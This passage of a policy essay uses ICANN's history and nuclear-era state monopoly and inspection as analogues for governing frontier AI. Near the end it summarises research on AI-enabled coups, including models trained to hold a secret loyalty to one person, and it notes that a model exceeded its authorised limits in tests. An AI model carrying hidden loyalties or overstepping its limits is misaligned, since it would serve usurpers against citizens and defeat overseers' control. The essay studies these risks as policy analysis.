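| Direct its development | Defense Department and its researchers | NSF, its partners and volunteer engineers | Carriers, with engineers writing shared protocols | The same |
| Permit a new top-level domain | Postel, under contract | Postel, under contract | ICANN, with the Commerce Department's approval | ICANN |
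| Set uses | Defense Department | NSF, on the backbone | Carriers and websites, within the law | The same |
| Collect returns | Nobody | Nobody, on the backbone | Carriers, websites and sellers of names | The same |

The most disputed step, in 2016, changed only one row of the table. By then companies had held the rights to set uses and collect returns for two decades. The US government also keeps one form of control over names through an agreement with Verisign, which bought Network Solutions, that limits the wholesale price of a .com name.

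### How ICANN decides, and who can overrule it

ICANN is the best-known example of multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, governments, technical experts and civil society make rules together and no government is in sole charge. Its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) limit it to coordinating the internet's names and addresses, and bar it from regulating the services that use them or the content they carry. It could approve a .news domain, for example, but could not rule on the accuracy of a story published there.

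A new policy on domains like .com or .org goes through four main steps:

1. A group of domain sellers, trademark owners, other businesses and non-profits works out a proposal, and its council votes.
2. ICANN publishes the proposal at least 21 days before its board acts, and anyone can comment. If the proposal touches public policy, ICANN also asks a committee of governments for advice.
3. The board votes. If the council backed the proposal by a large enough majority, the board can reject it only with more than two-thirds of its votes. It needs 60% to reject advice on which the governments have reached consensus.
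4. The board publishes its reasons and how each director voted.

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight, groups representing different parts of the internet pick seven, and ICANN's president has the last seat. No government official can be a director, and at most five directors, not counting the president, can come from the same region of the world.

Someone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask its board to reconsider, though the board is judging its own work. A stronger remedy is a panel of three independent arbitrators, whose rulings are meant to bind ICANN. The panel decides whether ICANN broke its bylaws and does not overrule reasonable business judgements. In 2014 the board refused to give the retailer Amazon the .amazon domain after governments, led by Brazil and Peru, objected. A panel found in 2017 that the board had deferred to the governments without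 properly checking their reasons, and ICANN later gave Amazon the domain.

Five groups, including the committee of governments, can also act together as the "Empowered Community" to reject a budget, remove directors or dismiss almost the whole board. The governments cannot vote on whether to challenge a board action that was based on their own consensus advice.

The community has found it much easier to approve the board's decisions than to block them. In June 2026 the group representing ordinary users tried to stop a change to the bylaws, but the attempt lapsed because none of the other four groups supported it (Empowered Community Administration, 2026). BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* reports that a similar attempt failed the year before, and that blocking a change of this kind usually takes three groups. BTW Media still thinks the powers are real, and they may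 restrain the board even when nobody uses them. But individual internet users are the least able to use them alone.

### The attempted sale of .org

The best test of ICANN's accountability came in November 2019, when the Internet Society agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry (PIR), the non-profit that runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion (Murphy 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). More than 10 million names ended in .org, many of them belonging to charities and campaign groups. ICANN had lifted the cap on .org prices that summer, so these groups feared higher bills. They also worried that a profit-seeking owner might be quicker to suspend a controversial group's website.

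PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, and ICANN could not withhold it unreasonably. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) sets out what the board weighed. PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt, nearly four times its annual revenue. At 7% interest, for example, the debt would cost about $25 million a year, half of what PIR had been giving in grants. The board noted that the loan would benefit the seller and the investors but not .org's users.

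Ethos offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and personal data. But PIR's own board would have had to approve the council's members, and ICANN would have had to enforce the promises, which its directors did not want to do. PIR's non-profit status already protected users, and ICANN, which had no authority over content, was poorly placed to police a company's speech policy.

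On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse and said he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. The board refused fifteen days later, but left PIR free to apply again if a Pennsylvania court approved its conversion to a for-profit company.

Accounts differ on why ICANN blocked the sale of .org. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Stakeholder Feedback and AG Intervention Halt the Sale of .ORG* (2020) credited both the public outcry and the attorney general. Domain Name Wire (2020) speculated that ICANN had weighed the prospect of a lawsuit from Ethos against a fight with California. ICANN maintained that the attorney general's letter was only one factor. Not everyone in the internet community opposed the sale. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols and once chaired ICANN, had favoured it, as Botterman acknowledged in a letter to him, *Ethos/PIR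 decision* (2020).

The process was open by corporate standards, with published questions, a public forum and a long written explanation. But the effective protection came from a consent clause in a contract, backed by California's attorney general, who has power over charities. That office also helped keep OpenAI's non-profit in control of its business. Charities in Kenya or India used .org too, but no official who answered to them had similar power over ICANN.

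### Governments that wanted a larger role

Some governments have never accepted that a California non-profit should do this work. In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, with support from China and several Arab states, proposed giving governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal, but the final package included a non-binding resolution that all governments should have an equal role in governing the internet. The revised treaty had articles on network security and spam, which the United States and its allies feared could justify censorship. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did.

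Carpenter (2016), in *contract has expired, transition arrangements are now in effect*, recalled earlier discussions in which internet engineers feared that the ITU would claim the address functions, but also thought it undesirable to leave those functions with the American government.

The dispute was milder when the UN completed a twenty-year review on 17 December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reaffirmed that internet governance should remain multi-stakeholder. It also made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where participants discuss policy but cannot impose it, a permanent UN body. No country asked for a vote, though India thought the text wasn't ambitious enough, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*.

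Developing countries complained during the talks that governments and companies in richer countries were increasingly making decisions that affected them. Global Partners Digital (2025) describes a late dispute over whether the forum should have a separate part for governments. The compromise was a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part. This gave countries that want more state control a place to talk, but no power over ICANN.

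### Openness, growth and concentration

Defenders of the handover credit it with the internet's openness and growth. By the ITU's figures, the share of the world's population online rose from just over 15% in 2005 to 74% in 2025, though it is only 23% in low-income countries. There is good evidence that lifting NSF's limits on commercial traffic mattered, because they had kept that traffic off the backbone and companies had built networks to get around them. It is harder to credit ICANN with the growth since 2005, because cheap smartphones and private spending on networks probably did more.

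Critics reply that ICANN governs a part of the internet that gives little power to whoever controls it. While its community debated new domains, a few companies came to dominate search, social media and online advertising, and collected vast amounts of personal data. The UN's 2025 text also calls for efforts to tackle concentrated market power.

The critics are right about where power ended up, but the transfer of control over names and addresses probably did not cause it. If the Commerce Department had kept its contract, it would have had no more say over how Facebook used data. Governments already had other tools, including competition and privacy law, and could have used them sooner. The critics have a stronger case against the handover of the backbone, because NSF's hands-off approach helped establish the idea that the internet needed no special rules.

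ICANN might also have broken down if it had gained power over platforms. Governments with opposite views on free speech can share a list of domain names because the list doesn't determine what people may say online.

We can't observe how the internet would have developed if NSF had stayed in charge through the 1990s. The closest comparison is Minitel, an online service that France's state telephone operator launched nationally in 1982. The operator gave away small terminals and charged for most services through the phone bill, passing part of the money to the private companies that provided them. This state monopoly put a large part of the French population online years before most Americans had heard of the internet. By the mid-1990s, France had more than six million terminals and around 25,000 services, including banking and train booking.

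But Minitel hardly spread abroad, and its simple terminals and central billing made it hard to change. It closed in 2012. Its decline is some evidence that open protocols and many competing networks adapt better than one operator's system. It is weak evidence against public money or state direction, because the American government had paid for the internet's open protocols. France was also one mid-sized country using older technology, so Minitel cannot show how a state-run NSFNET would have turned out.

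### Where AI differs

The American government could set terms for handing over the internet's naming system because it controlled that system. It chose ICANN to coordinate the names, kept a veto for 18 years and refused to pass its role to other governments. Private companies developed the leading AI models, so a government that wanted to set similar conditions for Anthropic or OpenAI would first have to gain control by law, purchase or pressure.

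Companies also had a strong reason to stay in the shared system. In the 1990s a few groups ran alternative lists of domains, but only a small fraction of users could reach the domains on them. A network with 1% of users would cut itself off from the other 99% if it abandoned the common protocols. By contrast, an AI developer that left an agreement to slow down would keep its customers and might win some of its rivals'.

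AI companies do cooperate on things like shared protocols. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software and data, to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Each company gains when more software works with its models. This shared interest makes a body like ICANN plausible for technical standards, such as how AI agents identify themselves to websites, but it gives little reason to expect that such a body would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

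### What evidence would help to settle it

The more than 200 national internet domains, such as .fr and .ke, offer a partial experiment in who should control names, because governments run some of them and private bodies run others. Researchers could compare prices, outages and how often critics of the government lose their domain names. Authoritarian governments may be more likely to run their own domains, so the most useful cases would be countries that switched between the two systems. If service and freedom stayed much the same after a switch, the choice between state and private control would matter less than either side claims.

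The European Union's Digital Markets Act offers a test of the critics' argument. Since March 2024 it has imposed special duties on the largest platforms without changing who controls the internet's names and addresses. If smaller rivals gain ground in Europe but not elsewhere, that would suggest the 1990s lacked platform law rather than continued state control of the network.

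## What nuclear technology shows about state monopoly and international control

The American government gave up its rights over the internet one at a time. With nuclear technology, it kept almost every right for itself in the summer of 1946, and that same summer it offered to hand much of its control to an international authority. The offer failed within months, and the domestic monopoly lasted eight years.

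### The monopoly at home

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb project in January 1947. According to the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), the law gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor). The law also covered related "processes and technical information of any kind" and barred the commission from sharing industrial know-how with other countries. Even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, lost access. It built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

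The commission hired contractors to do much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The state held the control rights while the contractors operated the equipment, much as Aschenbrenner imagines for a national AI project.

The state monopoly on nuclear technology produced weapons much faster than electricity. Nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). An Atomic Energy Commission reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in 1951, but the first full-scale American nuclear power station did not open until the end of 1957.

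The US Atomic Energy Commission put bombs before power stations. An opinion piece summarized by OODA Loop blames the state monopoly for this and treats it as a warning against nationalizing AI. But the Soviet and British governments also had monopolies, and they connected reactors to their public grids in 1954 and 1956 respectively. The American delay probably had more to do with the government's priorities than with its ownership of the reactors.

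### Private reactors with a limit on liability

In 1954 Congress let companies own and run reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, though the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Companies hesitated because one accident could ruin them and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

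The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped all claims from one accident at $560 million. The cap was 8% of the worst-case damage estimated in the commission's own study. If losses exceeded it, any further help for victims would depend on Congress.

Dean Ball's plan would also protect AI developers from some lawsuits, but the Price-Anderson Act does more for victims. It sets money aside for them, and since 1966 people harmed in a serious accident have not had to prove that the operator was careless. Reactor operators have since replaced most of the government's cover with a shared pool, now worth roughly $16 billion. The Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 23 trillion yen, or about $150 billion, so the public would still bear most of the cost of a disaster that size. Congress originally passed the Act for ten years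 but in 2024 renewed it for another 40, which is a reason to be cautious about "temporary" protection for a young industry.

The 1954 law also required the commission to promote the industry it licensed. At hearings in 1972, some of the commission's own experts questioned the emergency cooling systems that its leaders had defended. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

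But the new regulator had no general authority over the weapons plants, so private reactors had an independent inspector while the government continued to inspect most of its own facilities. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons plants, which can recommend changes but cannot order them.

### What secrecy hid at Hanford

Hanford made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and kept producing it until the late 1980s. Its chimneys released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine, most of it by the end of 1947. The Three Mile Island accident released fewer than 20 curies. Some of Hanford's iodine settled on pasture and reached children through milk.

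In December 1949 officials deliberately released about 8,000 curies, apparently to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The public learned of this only in 1986, when the Energy Department published 19,000 pages of old documents under pressure from residents and journalists. A later federal study of people exposed as children found no clear link between their dose and thyroid disease. Even so, because of the secrecy, nobody could advise parents to take the simple precaution of buying different milk.

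Hanford still has about 55 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, containing about 128 million curies of radioactivity, according to *Hanford Cleanup*, a May 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In the three groups of tanks the report examines most closely, officials assume 12 of the 43 older tanks are leaking. The Energy Department started turning some of the less radioactive waste into glass only in 2025. It expects active clean-up of the whole site to last until 2086 and cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, or about $1,100 to $1,700 per American.

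In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, public ownership is safer because officials weigh the harm from a shortcut against the savings. Hanford's officials may have weighed the harm and decided that the plutonium was worth it, but nobody outside could check their judgement. The Soviet Union hid even worse contamination at its plutonium plant, Mayak, where a waste tank exploded in 1957. Both governments were preparing for a possible war, and a private owner under the same orders might have behaved no better. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against a secret state project than against a public laboratory that publishes its work.

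### A plan for international ownership

In March 1946, a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos, finished a plan for the State Department known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to work out whether the owner meant to make electricity or bombs. If an international authority had the sole right to mine uranium, any national uranium mine would itself be a warning.

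The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and do all the dangerous work, including research on weapons. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it unusable in bombs, though this kind of denaturing turned out to be technically impossible. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed, each side would have some on its own territory and none would start far behind the others.

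President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and changed it substantially. On 14 June he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech revolutionary in its proposals and accurate in its fears. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a very different plan.

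| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs mines and refineries? | The international authority | Private industry, under the authority's licence or inspection | No international owner |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | In the last stage, with no date | In a late stage, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
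| What happens to a country that cheats? | Openness warns the others in time to respond | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly atomic attack | Its own laws set the penalties |
| Can a great power veto action? | The report leaves this open | No, on atomic matters | Yes |

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. Critics, including Dean Acheson, thought this was a mistake because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a vote in the Security Council could hardly stop them. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively blocked the plan because it could not work without Soviet consent.

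### Whether the plan could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that the plan had enough separate problems that it would have failed even without some of them. Their evidence supports this fairly well.

Even if Baruch had presented the original report unchanged, the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage and could have gone on making them in the meantime, while the Soviet Union would have revealed its laboratories and uranium deposits much earlier. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that Baruch's version asked Moscow to give up the only two things it had to bargain with before Washington decided whether to continue. Gromyko's order of events moved the risk to the Americans, because only one side was armed and one of them had to go first.

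Monitoring created a similar problem. Inspectors needed wide access to be sure that nobody was secretly building a bomb, but a map of Soviet nuclear sites would also have shown an attacker where to strike. The Soviet Union had reason to fear an attack. During the American monopoly, several generals favoured attacking it before it could build a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher well known for his pacifism, called for threatening war.

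Neither government wanted the plan enough to take these risks. By August 1945 Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors. American officials wanted atomic weapons to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

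Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is a single case and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. They also list changes that might have made agreement possible, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a more equal balance of power. The second matters for AI because the United States and China both have capable developers, so neither would have to disarm while the other kept a monopoly. But Washington's confidence in its lead may still hinder agreement, as Groves's confidence did.

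### What governments built instead

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) contrasts the commission's ambition with the "partial measures" that followed, and suggests that targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Together, the three main measures left ownership with states and companies.

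The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks governments' reports of how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras, then return to see whether any material is missing. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

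The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, makes these inspections compulsory for most of its members. Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* explains that five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

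In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Countries that sell nuclear equipment then added their own controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and under what conditions. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still built a private network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

President Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, though dozens could have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five of the ten as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined after dismantling its arsenal. North Korea is the only country that has joined and then built a weapon.

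The treaty doesn't deserve all the credit for that impressive record. Many countries had American or Soviet protection and little need for a bomb, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Early efforts to share civilian nuclear technology probably also helped some countries move towards nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms are also unequal. The recognized nuclear powers still have most of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, more than half a century after promising to work towards disarmament. India has long refused to join because the treaty allows some countries the bomb and forbids it to the rest. An AI agreement that let the leading countries keep their frontier models and forbade all others to build one would invite the same complaint. It might be harder to defend, since poorer countries would give up medicines and economic growth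 as well as a weapon.

### What inspectors missed, and what they could not prevent

Iraq was a treaty member with regular inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been working on several ways to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting for years, where they had been checking the buildings Iraq declared. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. Most countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

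In 1992, international inspectors found that North Korea's declaration of plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had years of warning but could not agree on measures that would stop it.

Inspectors were in Iran's nuclear sites almost every day until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They had recorded 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 60%. That contains around 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further.

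The IAEA's latest report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), gives a timeline of events in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing the next day, the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. A new arrangement signed in Cairo in September lasted ten weeks before Iran declared it void.

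A second war began in February 2026. By 13 November inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station, and the agency could not say where the enriched uranium was. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's finding that it could not rule out diversion, but this is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from an outlet close to Hezbollah, reports that 23 of the board's 35 members voted in favour and that Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto new penalties in the Security Council.

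Iranian members of parliament were still debating withdrawal from the NPT in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A spokesman quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* called membership "meaningless" because it had not protected the country from attack. Iran also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. This complaint omits that Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the 3.67% limit in a 2015 agreement, although the United States had abandoned that agreement first.

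Still, other governments will have noticed that attacks followed the agency's findings. Any country asked to open its data centres to an AI inspectorate could fear the same, especially as some strategists discuss bombing rivals' data centres. A treaty could at least forbid attacks on inspected sites. India and Pakistan have had such an agreement for their nuclear installations since 1991, and exchange lists of the sites every January, despite several armed clashes.

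### Uranium, chips and files

Nuclear technology and advanced AI both have civilian and military uses, and some experts think each could kill a large part of humanity. Most of the differences between them make AI harder to control.

| Property | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI | Effect on control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Uranium and plutonium, in amounts that physics largely fixes | Advanced chips, in numbers that fall as methods improve | Possible now, weaker over time |
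| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each listed dual-use item | One to three companies at many steps | Easier |
| Civilian value at the start | Uncertain | Large, with customers already dependent on it | Harder |
| Copying | A stolen design still needs material and factories | A stolen model needs only computers to run it | Much harder |
| Tests | Explosions that others can detect from far away | Work inside ordinary-looking data centres | Harder |
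| Investment | Almost entirely public at first | Mostly private | Harder for a state to take over |
| Military value | Levels off once a country can survive an attack and strike back | No obvious limit | Harder to agree where to stop |

Belfield, the source of the supplier counts, concludes that chips may be easier to track than nuclear equipment. That seems right for large training runs. But a country that surrenders all its enriched uranium and plutonium no longer has a bomb, because the material is part of the weapon, whereas a developer that surrendered its chips after training would still have the model and could run it on someone else's chips.

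The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is probably how easily they can be copied. Soviet spies obtained detailed American designs, but the Soviet Union still needed years of work on reactors and uranium, at a cost that one historian thinks exceeded that of the American project. A thief with a frontier model's parameters could skip nearly all the equivalent work. Vermeer notes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came to rely on tracking physical things, because secrets couldn't be taken back once they were out. He considers encryption a better warning about software than nuclear weapons are. The US government tried to restrict the export of encryption programs and failed, partly because people could share the code freely.

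Nuclear tests can be detected, but a state can build bombs without them, so the contrast with AI is smaller than it first appears. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust, while South Africa built six bombs without testing any, and Israel has never confirmed a test. AI developers can also hide their internal models, though a commercial developer eventually has to release something to earn money.

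A state monopoly is more expensive to create when private investors have funded the technology. The government paid for nearly all of the bomb project, which cost about $2 billion (some $35 billion in today's money), so Congress had almost no private owners to compensate in 1946. Buying out today's frontier developers would be enormously expensive.

### Which lessons still hold

Vermeer suggests matching the form of control to the kind of AI. Nuclear-style international rules might suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track. Low-risk systems could be governed like the internet, and dangerous ones that many people can build could be governed like genetic engineering. This is sensible, but a model may not stay in its category for long. Because open-weight models are so close behind the leading closed ones, an ability that needs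 a giant data centre this year could be available to download next year. Controls on chips would then delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it, and governments would need to use the delay to prepare defences.

Vermeer also doubts that any country could keep a monopoly on frontier AI. The nuclear case strongly supports his view, because the United States lost its monopoly in four years despite the advantages of secrecy and scarce materials. The AEC's break-up is also relevant to AI, because an agency that wants an industry to succeed has a motive to overlook its dangers, whatever the technology. Hanford shows that a government also needs an outside inspector for its own projects.

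The case for international ownership is weaker. No government has ever given an international body control of the most dangerous nuclear work, so there is no record of how well this would work. The IAEA's history gives more support to inspection as a way to find violations, but stopping them has depended on what the great powers were willing to do.

### What would change these conclusions

A trial could show whether inspectors can monitor AI by tracking chips, as they monitor nuclear technology by tracking uranium. The United States and an ally could each declare their large data centres, then let a separate team try to hide training runs from the other's inspectors. If the inspectors usually found the runs, the nuclear model would look much more useful for AI. The result would need updating as training methods improved, so researchers should also measure how quickly the amount of compute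 needed for a given dangerous ability falls.

If Iran lets inspectors back and they can account for the missing uranium, the nuclear inspection system will have survived an attack on a country it was monitoring. If Iran instead leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other countries start refusing inspections for fear of being bombed, any AI inspectorate would have to offer its members protection from attack as well as access to chips.

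To study state monopoly, researchers could compare safety records at the Energy Department's plants with those at similar private plants under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before and after Congress created the outside board in 1988. A large improvement after 1988 would suggest that a state-owned AI laboratory could be reasonably safe with an independent inspector. If safety changed little, Hanford would be a reason to worry about public ownership of dangerous technology as well as secrecy.

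## Which arrangement most invites abuse of power

The atomic bomb gave American presidents enormous power over other countries but much less over their own citizens. Presidents still needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to fund it through taxes. Very capable AI might do much of that work, and whoever commanded it would have less reason to fear that people would refuse to cooperate.

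People have stopped coups by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, took over Berlin with the help of rebel troops. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers across the country went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. If AI systems had run Kapp's ministries and railways, a strike would have mattered much less. Germans would have depended on his goodwill, a condition Pettit calls domination.

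### How someone could use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader. This can happen gradually and in public, as a way to save money or lives.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone with control over a model's training makes it secretly serve one person. The model then spreads through the army, ministries and companies, and may pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
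- **Exclusive access.** A small group keeps far more capable AI than anyone else has, and uses it for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

A head of state is best placed to use open loyalty, because he already commands the army and can make the change look legal. A company chief has no army, so his best route is probably a hidden loyalty in models that the government buys, though he could also keep the company's best model for himself.

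How easily the director of an international body could abuse power depends on what the body owns. The director of an exclusive laboratory, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could make its models secretly loyal to them or use capabilities that no one else can access. The head of an inspectorate with no models of its own could do neither. MAGIC's member countries would still have their armies, and a staff drawn from many countries would make a secret harder to keep, but no rival laboratory could examine the models.

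A president who also runs the country's only AI project would probably be the most dangerous, because all three routes would be open to him.

No army could run on today's AI systems, and anyone using AI to seize power would have to trust it. A model that exceeds its authorized limits, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, would worry coup plotters as much as it would office users. But developers are working hard to make models follow instructions. If they succeed, AI would be less likely to escape human control but more useful to whoever gives the orders.

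### One project or several

Before publishing *AI-Enabled Coups*, the research organization Forethought asked whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The main arguments it considers for merging concern security and racing. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. Its managers would also have no Western competitor tempting them to skip safety work.

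Merging companies into a single project may improve security and reduce racing less than it seems. The government could provide strong security to several companies, or require them to have it. A single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Regulation could slow a race between companies, while teams inside one project might still race each other. Competitors also have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

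The effect on competition with China is even less clear. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, giving the United States time to pause when the work became most dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, and politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

The main drawback of merging AI companies into a single project is that it removes outsiders with the expertise to spot an abuse and a motive to expose it. A company with competitors also has to sell its best models to keep up, so its customers always have models nearly as capable as its own, whereas a single project could keep its best models to itself. The project would probably also work more closely with the president, whose attention would no longer be divided among several companies.

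A single project could include checks on its power, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought replies that these checks would be policies, which a powerful project could abandon more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Its best guess is that merging projects would do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

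However, more projects mean more leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose each project's leader has a 10% chance of trying, and a leader without rivals would succeed half the time. A single project then carries a 5% risk. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries rises to 41%. Rivals would have to cut the success rate of each attempt from 50% to about 10% to bring the total risk back to 5%. If they cut it to 2%, the total would fall to about 1%. Rivals could probably do this if their models were almost as capable as the usurper's, but not if one project were far ahead.

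The calculation also leaves out the head of state, who would be the same person for all five companies if they were American. Forethought itself expects AI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are. In the summer of 2026, the administration restricted access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies also share suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, and a few cloud companies rent out much of the computing power. An official who controlled the supply of chips could pressure every developer at once.

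Having several companies would still make it harder for officials to abuse power quietly, because they would have to approach each one and any of them could object in public, as one did in February 2026.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems use deadly force without human control. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

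Amodei gave a separate reason for each restriction. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and he did not think Claude was reliable enough to fight without people in control. The restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told Amodei that he understood the concerns but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other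 as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it up to six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

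Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a company that used Claude to answer customers' questions from working for the military, as the California court pointed out in a March opinion. The court also noted that officials had never before labeled an American company a supply chain risk. The government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

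Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract they had been negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

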